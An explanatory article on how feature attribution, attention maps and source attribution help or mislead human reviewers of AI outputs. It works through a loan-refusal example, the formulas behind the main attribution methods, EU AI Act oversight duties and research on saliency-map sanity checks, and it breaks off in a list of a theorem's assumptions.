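# Feature attribution, attention maps and source attribution as explanations for human reviewers of AI outputs

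## What does a human reviewer need from an explanation?

Feature attribution, attention maps and source attribution are three ways to explain an AI system's output, and all belong to the field of explainable AI (XAI). Feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a table column, a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to the output. An attention map shows the weights a transformer, the type of model behind most current language systems, uses to combine information from different positions in its input. Source attribution links an output, or one sentence of it, to the documents or training data that support it or influenced it.

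In the workplace, the people who see these explanations are often reviewers, who check an AI system's output and can accept, question or override it. The provider develops the system and supplies it to others, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

### One loan application, three displays

A finance company scores customers who want a higher credit limit from 0 to 100 and approves those with 50 or more. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people read too much into explanations, used this set-up with its participants. The score rests on six financial factors, among them the share of available credit already in use, the rate of on-time payments and the months since the last credit application. Say that an applicant, Alex, scores 44, and a loan officer has to confirm or reverse the refusal. Say also that a language model has gone through Alex's letter, the bank statements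 and the company's lending policy, and has drafted a memo that recommends refusal. (The 44, the memo and the figures below are illustrations, not data from the study.)

With feature attribution, the officer sees a bar chart next to the score. The chart starts from 58, the average applicant's score. High credit use takes off 17 points, the payment record adds 6, a recent credit application takes off 5 and the other factors together add 2, which gives 44. The average applicant is the reference input, the case the method compares this one with, and a different reference would give different bars. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed a real chart of this type to 15 German heart specialists and other clinicians. It used SHAP, a widely used method, to break down a patient's risk of worsening heart failure into contributions from seven blood values. Most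 found the chart intuitive, though several needed help with the axis first and one cardiologist admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is.

An attention map next to the memo would show the officer Alex's letter, with each word shaded darker the more weight the model gave it when producing the word "refuse". For example, "arrears" might be dark and "since repaid" pale. The shading shows how the model mixed information at one step of its computation, but not whether the memo would have been different without the dark words.

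Source attribution adds links to the memo. The sentence "the policy rules out increases for customers who use more than 80% of their credit" links to a paragraph of the lending policy that the officer can open. A source supports a statement if the statement follows from it, which the officer can check by reading. This does not show whether the model used the paragraph. Context attribution investigates that by measuring how much each passage in the prompt changed the output, and training-data attribution by looking for the training examples behind the output.

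### What the reviewer has to decide

The officer has to judge, to begin with, whether this particular output is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Their illustration is a maze. An AI system reports that there is a way through, and without further help the person must either trust the report or solve the maze. Once the system draws the path, following the line is enough. (The check is lopsided, since a path that runs through a wall does not prove that no other path exists.)

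Feature scores rarely let a reviewer verify the answer. The bar chart describes how the model arrived at 44 but doesn't help the reviewer judge whether Alex will repay. At least part of the memo is easier to check, because a statement about the lending policy is already true or false. Fok and Weld make a similar exception for factual questions, where a passage from a trusted source can be enough to confirm the answer.

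Reviewers have a different task when they look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data without being good reasons for it. Suppose that past applicants who used a debt-advice charity's letter template often defaulted, and that the language model now recommends refusal whenever the template's opening line appears. Refusing Alex may even be correct, so to see the problem the officer needs accurate information about what the model computed. The officer probably needs it for many applications, because a single highlighted opening line looks like an accident. Fok and Weld restrict their argument to individual decisions and accept that explanations of a model's process may well help people debug the model or predict how well it will generalise.

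A reviewer also needs to know about evidence that played no part in the output. Alex may have started a better-paid job last month. If none of the six factors records it, the chart has no bar for it, and only someone who knows the case from elsewhere will notice the omission. If the letter mentions the job and the memo does not, a pale patch on an attention map or a missing citation might alert the officer. The clinicians whom Haas and colleagues interviewed noticed similar gaps. Some wanted normal ranges next to the blood values, and one said that for several of them "the trajectory matters more than a single value". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that explanation tools typically clarify routine decisions and may not expose the unusual cases that the system is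 ill-equipped to handle, even though oversight matters most in those cases.

Finally, the officer decides whether to override. Besides doubting the output, the officer has to weigh a wrong refusal against a wrong approval, know roughly how often the system errs on applicants like Alex, and be free to act. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that effective oversight requires causal power, epistemic access (knowing what one needs to know about the situation), self-control and intentions that fit the role. An explanation can contribute to epistemic access but does little for the rest. Advisers in Poland's job centres, for example, faced obstacles that better charts would not have removed. According to the EDPS, they could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, but they had heavy workloads and little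 guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on when reviewers look at it. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician expected to open the explanation only if the predicted risk clashed with their own impression of the patient. This saves time and suits the decision of whether to override the prediction, but the clinician would miss cases where the model used a shortcut to reach a prediction they agreed with.

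### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a person. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps users achieve their goal. A reviewer's goal is to accept right outputs and to question or override wrong ones, and from here on "usefulness" means whether an explanation helps them do that. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* sets much the same standard for doctors, calling explanations actionable when they help people see when to accept, question or disregard a recommendation.

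One example is enough to distinguish the three. A model uses letters from loan applicants to flag the applicants likely to default, and a display colours some of the words in the letters.

- Suppose the model's decision depends a little on each of the 900 words in a letter, and the display shows every tiny share correctly. It is faithful. To the officer it looks like noise, and it offers nothing to check.
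- Suppose instead that the display colours "lost my job" and "arrears" wherever they occur, whatever the model did with them. Officers will find this convincing. It is unfaithful, and because the colours are the same on right and wrong flags, it is no help in telling them apart.
- Jacovi and Goldberg invented a stranger display, which colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with it, although it reflects nothing of the model's reasoning. Change it to colour commas for right and full stops for wrong, and the plausibility goes too. An officer who had worked out the code would still catch every error.

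Nobody could build the last display without already knowing the right answers, but it illustrates why better reviewer performance shows only that an explanation is useful, not whether it is faithful to the model. Similarly, if reviewers find an explanation sensible, that shows only that it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since all explanations simplify, and would prefer to grade faithfulness by degree.

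The heart-failure interviews show how easily a plausible explanation can win trust. Ten of the 15 participants remarked that the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical judgement; one said of the top-ranked blood value, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Eleven said something positive about the chart and trust. Yet Haas and colleagues built the model from only 173 observations and state that it is not adequate for clinical use. The study measured participants' satisfaction with displays for a single patient case, so it does not show whether the chart would have helped anyone catch a wrong prediction.

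Researchers disagree about how much it matters that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to how well people decide with AI advice, because people benefit from being able to verify the advice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Most of the disagreement comes from the different tasks the two pairs have in mind. A loan officer can check a sentence against the lending policy without knowing whether the model used that paragraph of the policy. But an officer who writes to Alex that high credit use was the reason for the refusal needs to know that the model relied on it. Anyone looking for shortcuts in the model's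 reasoning also needs a faithful explanation.

### The models behind the displays

The model limits which of these explanations a provider can produce and how faithful they can be. A model here is a mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, come from training on examples.

Boosted trees are a common choice for tables like Alex's six factors. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the columns that ends in a number. Training adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors the earlier ones leave, and the model's output is the sum of their numbers. A convolutional network is a neural network used mostly for images. It slides small filters across the picture to detect local patterns such as edges, and its later layers combine these into larger shapes.

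Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each possible next token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A feature score in logits does not translate into a fixed number of percentage points, because the effect of a one-unit rise depends on the starting logits. For example, if "refuse" and "approve" are the only options and have equal logits, raising the logit of "refuse" by 1 lifts its probability from 50% to 73%. If "refuse" instead starts with a logit of 2 and "approve" with 0, the probability of "refuse" is e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 88%, and the same rise brings it to 95%.

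A gradient measures how fast an output, such as a logit, rises or falls as one input number changes slightly. Software can compute gradients efficiently by working backwards through a neural network. The output of boosted trees changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and useless for explanation.

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer. Positions exchange information in a step called attention. For each position, the model computes weights that add up to 1, then blends in information from other positions in those proportions. Every layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own weights. A large model can have hundreds of heads, so a single attention map of Alex's letter depends on someone's choice of which heads to show or how to average them.

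A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system produced Alex's memo. A search component fetches relevant documents, the software places them in the prompt, and a language model uses them to answer. The system's provider may not have built the language model. If the model has open weights, the provider can download it, compute gradients and read the attention weights. If the model is available only through an interface, the provider can only send text and get text back, sometimes with probabilities for the most likely tokens. That usually limits the provider to perturbation, which means changing or removing part of the input to see how the output changes.

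### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union the choice of explanation also has a legal side. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must supply these systems in such a way that the people who oversee them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
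- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, a tendency that explanations have strengthened in some experiments;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system.

The article's wording on interpretation includes "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", but it doesn't name a method. Article 13 sets separate duties on the information that providers must give deployers.

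These obligations do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review places credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second, so the rules would apply to Alex's loan officer about eight months before they apply to a cardiologist with a high-risk device. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

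Guidance so far also leaves the choice of method open. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes compliance questions about which tools a provider offers, and mentions feature importance, examples and counterfactuals (small changes to the input that would reverse the output) as possibilities. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment aid for EU institutions and not a test of legal compliance, includes a plain-language summary of the system's logic or of the reasoning in each case, a trace from each decision to its grounds, and a confidence score. An institution could provide all three without showing its reviewers a feature chart or an attention map.

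## How does feature attribution divide credit among the parts of an input?

Let f be the model, x an input with parts x₁, x₂ and so on, and f(x) the output. Most feature-attribution methods also need a reference input, x′, to represent the absence of a part. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often give different scores for the same output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of the disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference input and how a method removes a part.

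Suppose a lender grades applicants on two warning signs, missed payments and credit use, and uses the larger grade as the applicant's risk score. One applicant has a = 3 for missed payments and b = 2 for credit use, so the score is 3. The reference input is an applicant with no warning signs, (0, 0), who scores 0. Feature attribution assigns each sign a share of the 3 points.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

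The cheapest method multiplies each part by the gradient at x:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the example, a is larger than b, so a slight rise in a would raise the risk score by the same amount, and a slight rise in b would not change it. The gradients are therefore 1 and 0, and the attribution scores are 3 × 1 and 2 × 0, or (3, 0). The method treats the model as if its slope were the same everywhere as at x, and calculates what each part would contribute to that simpler model.

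Multiplying the gradient by the input fails when the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. The curve is almost flat at x = 1, so this method gives the only input a score of 0.034, although that input accounts for the whole rise.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method follows a straight line from the reference input to the real one and collects the gradient along the way:

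scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, software takes 20 to 300 small steps along the line, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in part i. On the flattening curve, this recovers the full 0.993. In the lender's example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (3, 2), and a is greater than b at every point after the start, so the scores are again (3, 0). Integrated gradients show the officer which parts drive the output when all of them increase together from the reference to their actual values.

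The method can expose shortcuts. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that the network used the name "charles" as a cue for yes-or-no questions.

### Removing one part at a time

Removal (also known as occlusion or leave-one-out) replaces a single part with its reference value and records how far the output falls:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

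Without the missed payments, the applicant's risk score drops from 3 to 2, so a gets 1. Without the credit use, the risk score stays at 3, so b gets 0. These attributions add up to 1 instead of 3 because either sign alone is enough to produce the other two points, so those points remain when only one sign is removed. Removal shows what would have happened if only that part had been absent.

### Shapley values and SHAP

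Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start from the reference input, switch the parts to their real values one by one in a random order, and note how much each adds when its turn comes. A part's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders. The lender's example has two:

- If a comes first, it adds 3, and b then adds 0.
- If b comes first, it adds 2, and a then adds 1.

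The averages are (2, 1). With n parts the formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs through every set of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the output when only those parts are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this idea. Its scores and a base value add up to the model's output, so they suit a bar chart like the one the loan officer saw for Alex. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) gives a real example from credit scoring, in which a model predicted default with a score of 1.00, against an average of 0.53 over the data set. The difference of 0.47 was divided among the features, with 0.36 attributed to the unpaid balance.

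The formula doesn't define v(S), and a model that expects six factors cannot run on two. One solution is to fill in the missing factors from a fixed reference input. Another is to fill them in from many real cases and average the outputs. A third, the conditional version, averages only over cases that match the known factors. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally but assume that the factors are independent to make it computable, which turns it into the second version.

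The choice between conditional and fixed-reference scores matters to someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden column. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a model that computes y² and ignores x. For a case with x = 5 and y = 5, both very rare in the data, the output is 25, against an average of about 2.5. The conditional score measures what x reveals about the output. Because x = 5 is enough to identify the case, x gets credit for half of the difference, 11.25. The fixed-reference score measures what the model does with x, so x gets 0.

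Researchers disagree about which version is better. Sarpong and Commey cite one group that recommends filling the gaps without regard to the known parts, because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Another group, working on risk management, objects that this gives the model combinations of parts that never occur in practice.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, builds a simple imitation of the model around one input. It creates many versions of the input with some parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula g to the results. The coefficients of g are the scores. Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimises

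Σ over z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z runs through the altered versions, π(z) gives more weight to those closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas.

LIME's scores depend heavily on what its user counts as "near" the original input. The lender's example has four versions: both signs (output 3), only a (3), only b (2) and neither (0). With equal weights and no penalty, the best-fitting coefficients are (2, 1), the same as the Shapley values. If each removal halves a version's weight, they become (1.67, 0.67). As the weight concentrates further on the original, they approach (1, 0), the scores from removing each sign on its own.

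Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make such a fit return Shapley values for any number of parts. Their method, Kernel SHAP, weights each version of the input by (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where n is the total number of parts, k is the number present in that version, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from n. The weight is infinite for the complete input and the empty one, so the fitted formula has to match the model exactly on those two.

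### Why the answers differ

| Method | Scores for (a, b) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, 0) | What does each part contribute if the model keeps its present slope? |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 0) | Which parts drive the output as all grow together from the reference? |
| Removal | (1, 0) | How far would the output fall without this part alone? |
| Shapley values | (2, 1) | What does this part add on average, over all orders of arrival? |
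| LIME | (2, 1) to (1, 0) | Which simple formula best imitates the model near this input? |

All of these are correct. An officer who wants to tell the applicant what clearing the missed payments would do needs the value of 1 that removal gives. The gradient methods show which sign currently sets the score, which is a alone. A lender who wants a record of both signs that could have produced a high score needs the Shapley values, or LIME with suitable weights, because only these give b any credit.

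Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

The methods disagree because the parts interact. If the risk score were a weighted sum, then removal, Shapley values and integrated gradients would all give part i its weight times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and gradient times input would agree for a reference of zero. With the maximum, however, the effect of b depends on a. Suppose b rises from 2 to 3.1 while a stays at 3. Integrated gradients switch from (3, 0) to (0, 3.1) as b overtakes a, whereas the Shapley values move gradually to (1.5, 1.6).

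### How the reference input changes the scores

With the same applicant and the same model, a new reference can change a score's size and even its sign:

| Reference (a, b) | Difference to explain | Removal | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| (2, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 4) | −1 | (1, −1) | (0.5, −1.5) | (0.6, −1.6) |

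The applicant's credit use either counts against them or makes no difference when the reference is someone with no warning signs, but it counts in their favour when the reference is someone whose credit use is 4. In the middle row, the applicant and the reference have the same credit use, so b gets no credit and the methods agree.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that carries no signal and for which the model's output is near zero. For images they use a black picture, and for text they replace each token's list of numbers with zeros, which corresponds to no real text. Both choices affect the scores. Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the reference, so with a black reference a black pixel always scores 0, even if the model responds to a dark spot on the skin. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier study in which a zero reference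 and an average one could give most features opposite signs.

A chart that averages over many reference cases starts from the average of the model's outputs, which can differ from its output for an average applicant. For example, if two applicants have warning signs (0, 4) and (4, 0), their average risk score is 4, but an applicant with average signs, (2, 2), scores 2. Because the chart depends on the reference cases, a deployer who uses a different sample can change every bar without changing the model. For a refused applicant, a sample of approved applicants may be the most useful, since the bars then show how this applicant differs from people who got the credit.

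### Methods that use the network's layers

*Grad-CAM* (2016) produces heat maps for convolutional networks. It takes the last convolutional layer, where each filter k has a coarse map Aₖ of where in the image it found its pattern. The average gradient of the chosen class's score over that map becomes the filter's weight αₖ. The heat map at position p is then

max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(p))

and software stretches it to the size of the image. Suppose that for the class "dog", a fur filter has weight 0.5 and a water filter has weight −0.2. A position with 4 units of fur and 1 of water gets 1.8. A position with 3 units of water and no fur comes to −0.6, which the last step turns into 0. Grad-CAM shows which regions contain patterns that raise the score for this class. Evidence against the class looks the same on the map as no evidence at all.

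Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. The whole output starts as "relevance", and each layer passes it on to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between unit i and unit j in the next layer. The usual version adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If a unit has relevance 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 2, those inputs get relevance 6 and 4. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. In a simple network without added constants, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, which are (3, 0) in the lender's example.

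Transformers are harder because attention multiplies the attention weights by the "values" (the information that the weights mix), and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation (which rescales the numbers) as the main sources of unreliable scores. Its solution, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and sends relevance only through the values, so a token gets no credit for directing attention elsewhere.

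AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) does follow the attention weights. It splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, then carries the weights' half back through softmax, the formula that makes them add up to 1, using a linear approximation that loses some relevance. It passes relevance through normalisation unchanged, because a similar approximation there could lose 99% of it. The calculation takes about as long as one backward pass, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a modified gradient.

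Which version is better depends on the test. Achtibat and colleagues deleted words in order of relevance and measured how the output of the language model Llama 2 changed. On film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72 and integrated gradients 1.23, where higher is better. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each method's scores with those from removal, using BERT, an older and smaller transformer. On short film-review sentences, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with removal and AttnLRP only 0.22, while on longer reviews both were near 0.25. Integrated gradients had almost no correlation with removal on either set. A low correlation alone doesn't prove a method wrong, because removal and integrated gradients also give different correct answers in the lender's example.

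They also found that AttnLRP's attributions can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, which is harder to excuse. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, AttnLRP's rule gives the factors 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Removal gives each factor 24 in both cases. AttnLRP therefore breaks what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, the requirement that models that always give the same outputs should get the same attributions.

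Versions of LRP also differ in which parts of the network they cover. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early transformer versions did not redistribute relevance through the layers between attention steps. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) found that existing versions ignored positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's place in the text, and so violated conservation.

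### The axioms

Because nobody has a list of true scores to compare with, researchers often judge methods by axioms, properties that any reasonable division of credit should have:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Linearity:** if one model's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the reference differ in one part only, and the outputs differ, that part gets a score other than 0. A companion axiom gives 0 to any part the model never uses.
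- **Symmetry:** two interchangeable parts with equal values and equal reference values get equal scores.

The table assumes a fixed reference input. It is based on a comparison by Sarpong and Commey but differs where the definitions lead to a different answer. For example, they do not list gradient times input as satisfying symmetry, but the table does, because interchangeable parts with equal values have equal gradients.

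| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Sensitivity | Unused parts get 0 | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Removal | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley values | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME | depends | depends | depends | depends | depends |
| LRP | depends | yes | depends | depends | no |

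LIME's entries depend on its weights, its sample of altered inputs and its penalty. With equal weights, its formula for the lender's example gives 3.5 for the full input instead of 3. LRP's entries depend on the rules for each layer. Gradient times input looks complete in the lender's example, but for the product 2 × 3 × 4 it gives each factor 24, a total of 72 instead of 24. The table omits Grad-CAM because that method highlights regions rather than dividing up a total.

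Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy every axiom in the table but divide credit differently between a and b, so these axioms are not enough to choose between them. Both methods have uniqueness theorems, but each theorem has conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients are the only symmetric method among those that follow a single path from reference to input, whereas Shapley values average over many paths. Others later found counterexamples to some of the early uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave four sound versions. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem for Shapley values relies on a different property, consistency. If a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the part's score must not fall.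 But the theorem applies only after someone has chosen v(S), and Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the variety of possible choices makes the uniqueness claim meaningless in practice.

### What changes when the output is text

The methods described so far explain a single number. A memo written by a language model consists of hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability, so someone has to decide which number to explain.

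The simplest choice is the logit of one token, such as "refuse". Sundararajan and colleagues similarly explained the probability of each output token in a translation system. Most of the credit for the German "morgen" went to the English "morning". But a model bases each token on both the prompt and everything it has written so far. If Alex's memo says "in view of the arrears, refuse", much of the credit for "refuse" may go to the word "arrears" in the memo itself. The officer then has to ask where the memo's "arrears" came from.

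To explain a whole generated sentence, a method can use the logarithm of the sentence's probability, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. If the method is linear, each part of the input gets a score for the sentence equal to the sum of its scores for the tokens. Many of those tokens only complete a phrase or keep the grammar right, but they have the same weight in the sum as the token that states the decision.

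The officer often wants to know why the memo recommends refusal instead of approval. The number to explain is then the logit of "refuse" minus the logit of "approve". Suppose the word "application" in Alex's letter adds 2 to both logits, while "arrears" adds 1.5 to "refuse" and takes 0.5 from "approve". An explanation of the "refuse" logit alone ranks "application" above "arrears", but an explanation of the difference gives "application" 0 and "arrears" 2. Explaining the difference is best for deciding whether to accept or override the recommendation, provided that the comparison uses the alternative the officer is considering.

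*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) presents Grad-ELLM, a method that resembles Grad-CAM. At each step, it computes how strongly the next token's logit responds to each channel of an attention layer's output. It combines this with how much each input token contributed to the channel, sets negative totals to 0, and adds up the results over layers and steps. As with Grad-CAM, setting negative totals to 0 hides words that counted against the output.

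Grad-ELLM needs access to the model's internals, but Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) use only text in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They collect prompts and answers from the model and train a second network to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones. That network then helps train a third, which picks out the prompt sentences that matter most for a chosen sentence of the answer. They chose sentences over tokens because a token on its own is ambiguous. They describe their method as observational, not causal, because it learns which sentences go together and, once trained, does not query the model to test whether changing the prompt would change the answer. A reviewer should therefore treat the selected sentences as places to check for influence on the answer.

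Displays usually combine token scores into scores for words or sentences, and how they do so also affects the result. Adding positive and negative scores together preserves completeness, but a +2 and a −2 in the same sentence cancel out and make the sentence look irrelevant. Adding absolute values avoids this but favours long sentences. Removal scores shouldn't be added, because their sum can differ from the effect of removing the parts together. In the lender's example, the scores sum to 1, but removing both signs together lowers the output by 3.

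Shapley values also depend on the grouping. Suppose Alex's letter mentions credit use twice, each time worth 2, and missed payments once, worth 3, and the score is still the largest of these values. If the three mentions are separate parts, each mention of credit use gets 0.67, or 1.33 together. If the two mentions of credit use form one part, that part gets 1. Splitting a point into several phrases can therefore raise its share of the credit even though the output stays the same.

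### What a reviewer can infer from a score

In the bar chart for Alex's application, credit use subtracted 17 points on the way from 58 to 44, and the recent credit application subtracted 5. The officer can infer that this model's output was lower than the chosen reference partly because of credit use, and that credit use had a larger effect than the recent credit application. With a fixed reference, a non-zero bar for a column the model should ignore is evidence that the model used it, and a good reason to question the output.

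The officer cannot promise Alex 17 more points for reducing the credit use to the average, because a Shapley value is an average over many combinations, most of which do not describe Alex. In the lender's example, a has a Shapley value of 2, but removing it lowers the score by only 1. To find out what a change would do, the officer has to rerun the model with that change. An attribution of 0 can also be misleading, since removing b had no effect only because a kept the output at 3.

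The scores also don't show what causes people to default. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attributions from causal effects, which describe what would happen if someone intervened, and point out that most attributions become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Suppose that people who lose their jobs often apply for more credit and later fall behind on payments. A model can then learn to give lower scores to people with recent applications, and the 5 points Alex loses for one may describe the model correctly. But waiting longer before applying would improve Alex's score without making repayment any more likely, and the officer would still have to find out whether Alex has lost a job.

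## When does a feature attribution mislead a reviewer?

A feature attribution can measure one thing correctly and still mislead a reviewer who thinks it measures something else. Some methods produce scores that hardly depend on what the model has learned, which is a more basic flaw.

### Maps that survive random weights

Researchers used to judge heat maps for images, also known as saliency maps, largely by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter test, which compares a trained network's map with the map produced after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Replacing the weights erases everything the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change completely. They applied the test to Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, randomising it in 17 steps from the output layer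 down to the input.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, because their maps changed when the model's trained weights were replaced with random ones. Guided backpropagation failed. This method follows the gradient back through the network but discards negative values. Its maps looked the same with random weights as with trained ones, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that finds outlines without using a model. A doctor who sees a tumour neatly outlined on such a map might be learning only where the edges in the scan are.

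With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became random almost as soon as the network's top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible in the heat maps much longer. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the picture shows through whatever the gradient is. A heat map that displays only the size of each score can therefore look convincing even when the network's weights are random.

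A second test shuffled the labels of the training images, so the network could only memorise which label went with each image. The integrated gradients map for a handwritten 0 still traced the digit, although this network had never learned to recognise 0s.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the first test, arguing that its results depend on the images and the task. In the paper's experiments, each picture contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered to each network, and both passed the modified test. Guided backpropagation may therefore be more useful than it appeared in 2018, at least when a picture contains more than one thing to highlight.

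The original test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model, finds that the maps change when the weights do, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a method that turned the weights into a pattern of meaningless dots would also pass. The test can rule out a method but can't establish that its maps are faithful.

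### Scores that do not predict the effect of a change

Suppose that an applicant's chart has a bar of +12 points for the 12 months since their last credit application. It is tempting to tell the applicant that waiting longer would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such advice can be no better than a guess. (The journal PNAS published the work in 2024.)

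Three simple models illustrate the problem. Each adds up a separate effect for every factor. The reference applicant has only just applied for credit.

| Model | How the wait affects the score | Attribution at 12 months | Effect of one more month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 point a month throughout | 12 | +1 |
| B | +2 a month up to month 9, then −2 a month | 12 | −2 |
| C | nothing up to month 9, then +1 a month | 3 | +1 |

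SHAP and integrated gradients both produce these attributions. Models A and B have the same bar, but another month helps the applicant in one and hurts in the other. Models A and C have different bars even though they respond to another month in the same way. The bar covers the whole distance from the reference to the applicant, while the advice depends only on how the model responds to changes around month 12.

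The theorem covers every method that is complete (its scores add up to the difference from the reference) and linear. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of separate effects, each part gets the score that its own effect would get alone. There are two assumptions:

- The part can vary continuously around its present value, and at least some of the reference cases lie outside the range of changes that the reviewer is asking about.
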